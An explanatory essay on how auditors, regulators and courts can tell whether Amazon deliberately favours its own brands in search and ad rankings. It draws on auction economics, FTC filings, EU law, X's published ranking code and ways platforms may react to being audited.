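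Own brands might instead bid like everyone else, but at a lower real cost. Suppose two rivals with equally relevant products bid 60 and 40 cents. Without Amazon in the auction, the first wins and pays 41 cents under the plain second-price rule. If AmazonBasics bids 70 cents, it wins and pays 61 cents, but that money only moves between Amazon departments. Amazon gives up the 41 cents it would have received, plus the commission on any sale the rival loses. An independent brand with the same bid would pay the full 61 cents.

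The soft reserves described in the FTC's 2026 complaint shrink this advantage. If Amazon would have charged the rival its full bid of 60 cents, an own-brand ad costs Amazon those 60 cents in lost advertising revenue, almost the same as the 61 cents an outsider pays. The lower cost of in-house ads therefore explains more of a gap in 2020, when few advertisers paid their full bid, than it would in 2024.

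Own-brand ads could also win because shoppers are more likely to click on them. According to PPC Land, Amazon says the average winning bid is about the 12th highest, so a more relevant ad can beat many higher bids. In 2019, Amazon told Congress that its own brands had better reviews, fewer returns and more repeat purchases than comparable brands. These strengths also help in the organic list, so they can't easily explain a twelvefold difference between the two lists. They could explain part of it if the ad system gives more weight to clicks and the organic system gives more weight to purchases.

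An algorithm optimised for profit may come to favour own brands without anyone intending it, as the stockout study suggested for products that Amazon sells. If managers later notice the effect and leave it in place, an audit cannot establish whether they intend it, because that depends on whether accepting a foreseen side effect counts as intention.

### Why a platform might give the slot away

A marketplace such as Amazon has reason to favour its own brands in some slots but not others. Suppose a slot brings 100 clicks and ten sales, whichever product fills it. A rival pays 50 cents a click and sells a $20 battery pack, and Amazon takes 15% of each sale. Amazon then earns $80 from the rival, $50 for the clicks and $30 in commission. If Amazon uses the slot for its own pack, it earns $70 at a profit of $7 per sale and $90 at a profit of $9. It therefore does better to sell the slot in the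 first case and keep it in the second.

Long and Amaldoss analyse this choice in a model where two outside sellers and the platform's own brand compete for a prominent ad slot. Their model includes an effect on prices that the example leaves out. The platform earns commission on the outside sellers' sales, so it has little reason to undercut them. An outside seller who wins the slot has no such reason to hold back, so it cuts prices and attracts shoppers who would otherwise have bought nothing, which also increases the platform's commission.

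The platform therefore gives up the slot when advertising strongly increases demand or when the commission is high, and takes it when the slot adds little. If the platform can also set the commission, it takes the slot when sellers have good alternatives, because those sellers will stay only if the commission is low, which makes their sales less valuable to the platform.

When the platform gives the slot to its own brand, shoppers in the model are worse off even though that brand is cheaper, because they lose the price cuts an outside seller would have made. The seller who would have won the auction is also worse off, but the seller who would have lost benefits, because the own brand draws away fewer of that seller's customers than the winner would have.

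The paper cites industry research in which Amazon left the top ad slot to other sellers in 60% of searches, put its own brand there in 20%, and had no such slot in the remaining 20%. These figures fit the model, but they would also fit an honest auction that own brands sometimes win. In the model, a platform interested only in profit would also leave most slots to rivals, so doing that doesn't prove even-handedness. Owning a brand also doesn't prove that a platform has a motive to promote it everywhere.

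### Documents from inside Amazon

The FTC's 2023 antitrust complaint against Amazon quotes company files that no crawler could have collected. According to the FTC, Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, began pushing Amazon in 2014 to "go big, very big" on advertising. Fortune (2023) reports that he also told executives to "[a]ccept more defects", and GeekWire explains that "defects" was Amazon's internal word for irrelevant ads. The FTC also alleges that executives privately acknowledged harm to consumers, since good organic content could hardly beat "barely relevant sponsored content".

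These are allegations until the FTC proves them. If they are accurate, they are strong evidence that Amazon knowingly made its results less relevant in exchange for advertising revenue. An auditor who found that top ads ranked poorly in the organic results could only have suspected this. But irrelevant ads from any seller count as defects, so the quotations don't show that Amazon set out to favour its own brands.

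In a separate passage of the complaint, which HackerNoon's *Amazon Manipulates Its Algorithms to Stay Ahead of Third-Party Private Label Competitors* reprints, the FTC alleges that Amazon buries organic results under recommendation boxes, such as one for "expert" recommendations, that display its private-label products. The Markup (2023) noted that the public version has redactions in the section on rankings, so the FTC may have evidence on this point that outsiders cannot see.

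The most direct public evidence about own brands concerns India. In October 2021, Reuters reported on internal strategy documents in which Amazon's Indian private-brands team described placing newly launched products among the first two or three search results. Amazon called the claims factually incorrect and unsubstantiated. One document dated from 2016, three years before Amazon told Congress that its ranking ignored own-brand status, so both accounts could be true if the practice had ended by then.

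The FTC's 2026 suit against Amazon over advertising prices illustrates how much company files can add. The FTC quotes notes from a 2024 discussion among senior executives that described a "clever non-transparent way to charge first price". Outside researchers could not have found this out. Amazon reports advertising costs to its customers only as totals for each keyword, and PPC Land quotes a 2019 planning document that described the reporting as "highly obfuscated". The FTC claims to have evidence of how the practice worked, that executives knew about it and that they did it for revenue. Amazon disputes the FTC's account and points out that its average price per click stayed flat from 2019 to 2024 after adjusting for inflation.

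Company files are also incomplete evidence of intent. In February 2026, the FTC asked the judge in the antitrust case to assume that Amazon had used auto-deleting messages on Signal, a chat app, to hide that its pricing rules were anti-competitive. Amazon called the accusation "reckless", Law360 reported. Lawyers also choose what to quote, and a sentence from an email may reflect one employee's view or a proposal that managers rejected.

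The antitrust case has not reached trial. In autumn 2024, Judge John Chun let the FTC proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims, according to Fortune (2024). The trial was then due to begin in October 2026. MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* reports that it was moved to 29 March 2027. The two sides have since argued over whether that date is realistic because Amazon also faces a trial in California, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. At the end of November, Rhodes (2026) reported in *Price Fixing* that both had filed their final pretrial answers. A judge will decide the case without a jury.

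### What X's published code left unanswered

Source code might settle questions that documents leave open. X published much of its recommendation code in 2023 and updated it in September 2025. In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer tested how much an outsider can learn from the code.

The release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish. The researchers began at the point where the system assembles a user's timeline and traced each decision back to its origin. They checked that the live timeline actually used each component, then placed it in one of four classes:

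- Fully inspectable: both the rule and its numbers are in the code. One example is a filter that drops posts more than 48 hours old.
- Dependent on a setting: the rule is visible, but X can change its strength. The code multiplies the score of a reply by 0.75, and by 0.75 again if the viewer doesn't follow the author. That leaves 56% of the original score, but only if the live system keeps these defaults.
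- Interface only: the code calls an outside system whose workings X hasn't released, such as the model that predicts whether a user will like a post.
- Opaque: the code contains only a name, such as a table of "evergreen" content that gets extra distribution.

The components that matter most for choosing and ordering posts fell into the last two classes. A post's score is a weighted sum of predicted reactions, such as likes and replies. All 30 weights in the public code are zero, so an auditor can see which reactions X can reward but not which ones it does.

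The treatment of paying users shows how evidence of intent can disappear from code. In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which users can buy by subscription, by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Someone had to choose those numbers, so they are good evidence of an aim. In the 2025 release, the multipliers are either gone or in code that no longer runs. The checkmark is now an input to the ranking model, which has learned how much weight to give it. Subscribers may still gain reach, but no multiplier in the active public code shows that someone decided to give it to them.

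A retailer could also replace an explicit rule with a trained model. If Amazon had a rule that boosted its own brands, auditors with access to the code would find it. If Amazon replaced that rule with a model that took the brand name as an input, the auditors would need the trained model and its data to find out whether the boost remained.

Programmers' comments are also weak evidence. X's language model, Grok, labels posts by political leaning, and a comment in the code describes the label as "used only for metrics tracking". The researchers found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the code can log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each user sees, and the researchers could not tell whether unreleased systems use those records.

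Without checking which components were live, the researchers could have made false accusations. Old code in the release refers to 36 settings that no longer exist, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. That code shows that X once built such filters, but not that it still uses them. The release also can't prove what runs now. Elon Musk, who owned the company, said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the public code has had two substantial updates. In January 2026, X published a rewritten version, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine.

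### When intent matters in law

An auditor who cannot prove intent may still have found a breach of the law, depending on the country and the charge.

| Law | What the authority has to show | Role of knowledge and intent |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | A gatekeeper ranks its own products more favourably than similar products from others | None for the breach itself, but a fine requires intent or negligence |
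| US Sherman Act, Section 2 | Monopoly power, and conduct that won or kept it by means other than a better product or good business | Helps courts interpret the conduct; a charge of attempted monopolisation requires specific intent |
| US FTC Act, Section 5 (deception) | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to their choice | None for the deception itself, but some civil penalties require knowledge |

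The EU rule covers "ranking and related indexing and crawling", and the Act defines ranking as the relative prominence a platform gives to goods or services, whatever technology it uses. This makes it harder for Amazon to defend a top slot by calling it a merchandising placement. Article 8 also requires the gatekeeper to demonstrate that it complies, so a well-supported finding of disparity can oblige Amazon to explain the difference.

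The word "similar" in the EU rule is hard to apply. A gatekeeper is allowed to rank its own product higher if that product is better, so the disputes about price, reviews and hidden quality also affect whether the ranking is legal.

The EU has so far gone further on other Amazon practices than on whether Amazon favours its own brands. In December 2022, Amazon made binding commitments to the European Commission to treat sellers equally when choosing the buy box offer and not to use their private sales data to compete with them. In March 2024, the Commission announced that it was gathering facts on whether Amazon favoured its own brands in its shop. By mid-2025, the Commission had opened formal proceedings under the Digital Markets Act against Apple, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, but not Amazon.

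To win a monopolisation case in the US, the FTC has to define a market, show that Amazon dominates it and show that the conduct helped to keep it dominant. A disparity in battery ads could be one piece of such a case but would not be enough on its own. Courts mostly judge the conduct by its effect on competition, and they use statements such as "accept more defects" to understand what that effect was likely to be. A US shop without a monopoly can generally favour its own products.

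A deception case depends on what the company told people. The Markup found own-brand placements on Amazon without a "sponsored" label, and these are relevant because shoppers could mistake an ad for a recommendation, whatever Amazon intended.

Agencies still allege that a company acted knowingly when they can. In its separate case over Prime subscriptions, the FTC (2023) wrote that Amazon had "knowingly duped millions of consumers" and described internal documents full of references to "accidental" signups. Alleging this allowed the FTC to seek civil penalties under a law on online subscriptions. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion.

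### A test of the European rule without intent

Haupt, in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, treats the EU ban as a rule about causes. A platform may rank its own product higher only because it predicts that shoppers will respond better to it. In symbols, the condition is

A ⊥ R | Y′, C

A indicates whether the platform owns the product, and R is the product's position. Y′ is the predicted response, such as the chance of a purchase, at each possible position, and C stands for the competing products. The formula means that once Y′ and C are known, A gives no further information about R.

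Suppose an own-brand battery and a rival would each sell to 8% of shoppers if ranked first. Over 1,000 searches with the same competitors, a fair rule that breaks ties at random would put each of them first about 500 times. If the own brand came first 700 times, its ownership would be affecting the ranking. But if the own brand would sell to 10% of shoppers and the rival still to 8%, a fair rule could put the own brand first in all 1,000 searches, which would look more lopsided to an outside auditor than the biased result.

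The platform could also cheat by inflating its predictions, for example by forecasting that 10% of shoppers would buy a product when only 8% would. Haupt therefore requires accurate forecasts of what would happen if the product moved in the ranking. The preferred method is to randomise the ranking in a small share of searches, perhaps one in 10,000, and compare the forecasts with actual purchases. Platforms would also have to screen for features that can stand in for ownership, such as shipment by Amazon. They could use those features in the forecast but not directly in the ranking.

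The auditor would need a record of each search that includes the forecasts at that moment, the features the platform says it ranks on, the owner of each product and what the shopper did. No crawler can collect the forecasts or the features.

The proposal avoids the need to establish intent, but it has two weaknesses. It measures merit by shoppers' present behaviour, so a platform can pass even if earlier favouritism is the reason its battery has an accurate 10% forecast. The test also presumes that the platform is fair unless the data show otherwise. A small sample rarely will, so a platform could pass by supplying too little data. That fits poorly with a law that requires the gatekeeper to demonstrate compliance. Regulators could avoid this second problem by setting the largest acceptable effect of ownership and requiring enough data to rule out anything bigger.

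### Platforms that react to auditors

All of these methods assume that the platform behaves the same way when someone is measuring it. A shop could easily recognise a crawler, since no ordinary shopper opens 10,000 backpack pages in one session. It might then serve different pages, either to mislead the auditor or because its defences against automated traffic leave out some ads.

An auditor can check whether a platform treats auditors differently from shoppers by disguising part of the collection. Two browsers on home connections and one on a university server could request the same battery pages at the same moment, from the same city and with the same empty history. If own brands held 16% and 15% of the ads in the home browsers but 9% on the server, the gap between the server and the home browsers would be much larger than the one-point noise between the home browsers. The server's pages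 would then not represent what shoppers see. Volunteers with a browser extension provide another check, because the platform has no obvious reason to treat them as auditors.

Auditors can learn more from changes after publication if they keep some of their searches unpublished. Suppose a team publishes its findings on batteries but also secretly crawls search results for towels. Six months later, the own-brand share of ads has fallen from 16% to 8% for batteries and from 14% to 13% for towels. About seven points of the fall for batteries are then specific to the category that the company knew about. If both shares had fallen equally, a general change of policy would be the better explanation. An auditor who repeats only the published searches can't tell whether the company repaired the whole system or only the tested part.

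A platform can also hide a gradual change among ordinary fluctuations. In the advertising case, the FTC alleges that Amazon raised its surcharges most around Prime Day and Christmas, when rising demand would disguise the increases. The manager of the auctions wrote that the company relaxed its limits when there were "enough confounders (e.g., seasonality)" to make the effect hard to detect.

Within about a week after Amazon's team removed one of the limits on 10 December 2021, more than twenty agencies and advertisers had complained about a sudden increase. In its prepared reply, Amazon blamed holiday shopping patterns. This suggests that auditors should compare the same weeks in different years and keep data from before a suspected change.

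Platforms can also remove public documents that auditors might rely on. The FTC alleges that Amazon removed a description of the second-price auction from a marketing page after learning of the investigation in October 2024, and did not tell the agency until August 2026. Amazon staff had written a research paper on how advertisers react to price changes, and in September 2024 a manager had it taken off the company's website and a conference's site. Auditors can guard against this by saving dated copies of a platform's public statements before they ask it any questions.

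When a platform changes its behaviour, the change is evidence that the platform could control that behaviour. MLex's *Amazon dialed down self-preferencing amid EU, US scrutiny, economist says* notes that Amazon's own products became less prominent in 2023, while the company was under EU and US scrutiny. If Amazon made this change deliberately, it could have done so sooner. Its reasons for not doing so remain unknown, since a company that considered its ranking fair might also change it to avoid a lawsuit.

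Publishing an audit also limits what the company can later deny. Amazon's managers might not have known how often the company's brands came first until The Markup sent Amazon its figures and method in 2021. If an auditor sends a platform a specific, reproducible result and finds the same gap a year later, the second measurement still doesn't prove intent, but the company can no longer claim it wasn't told.
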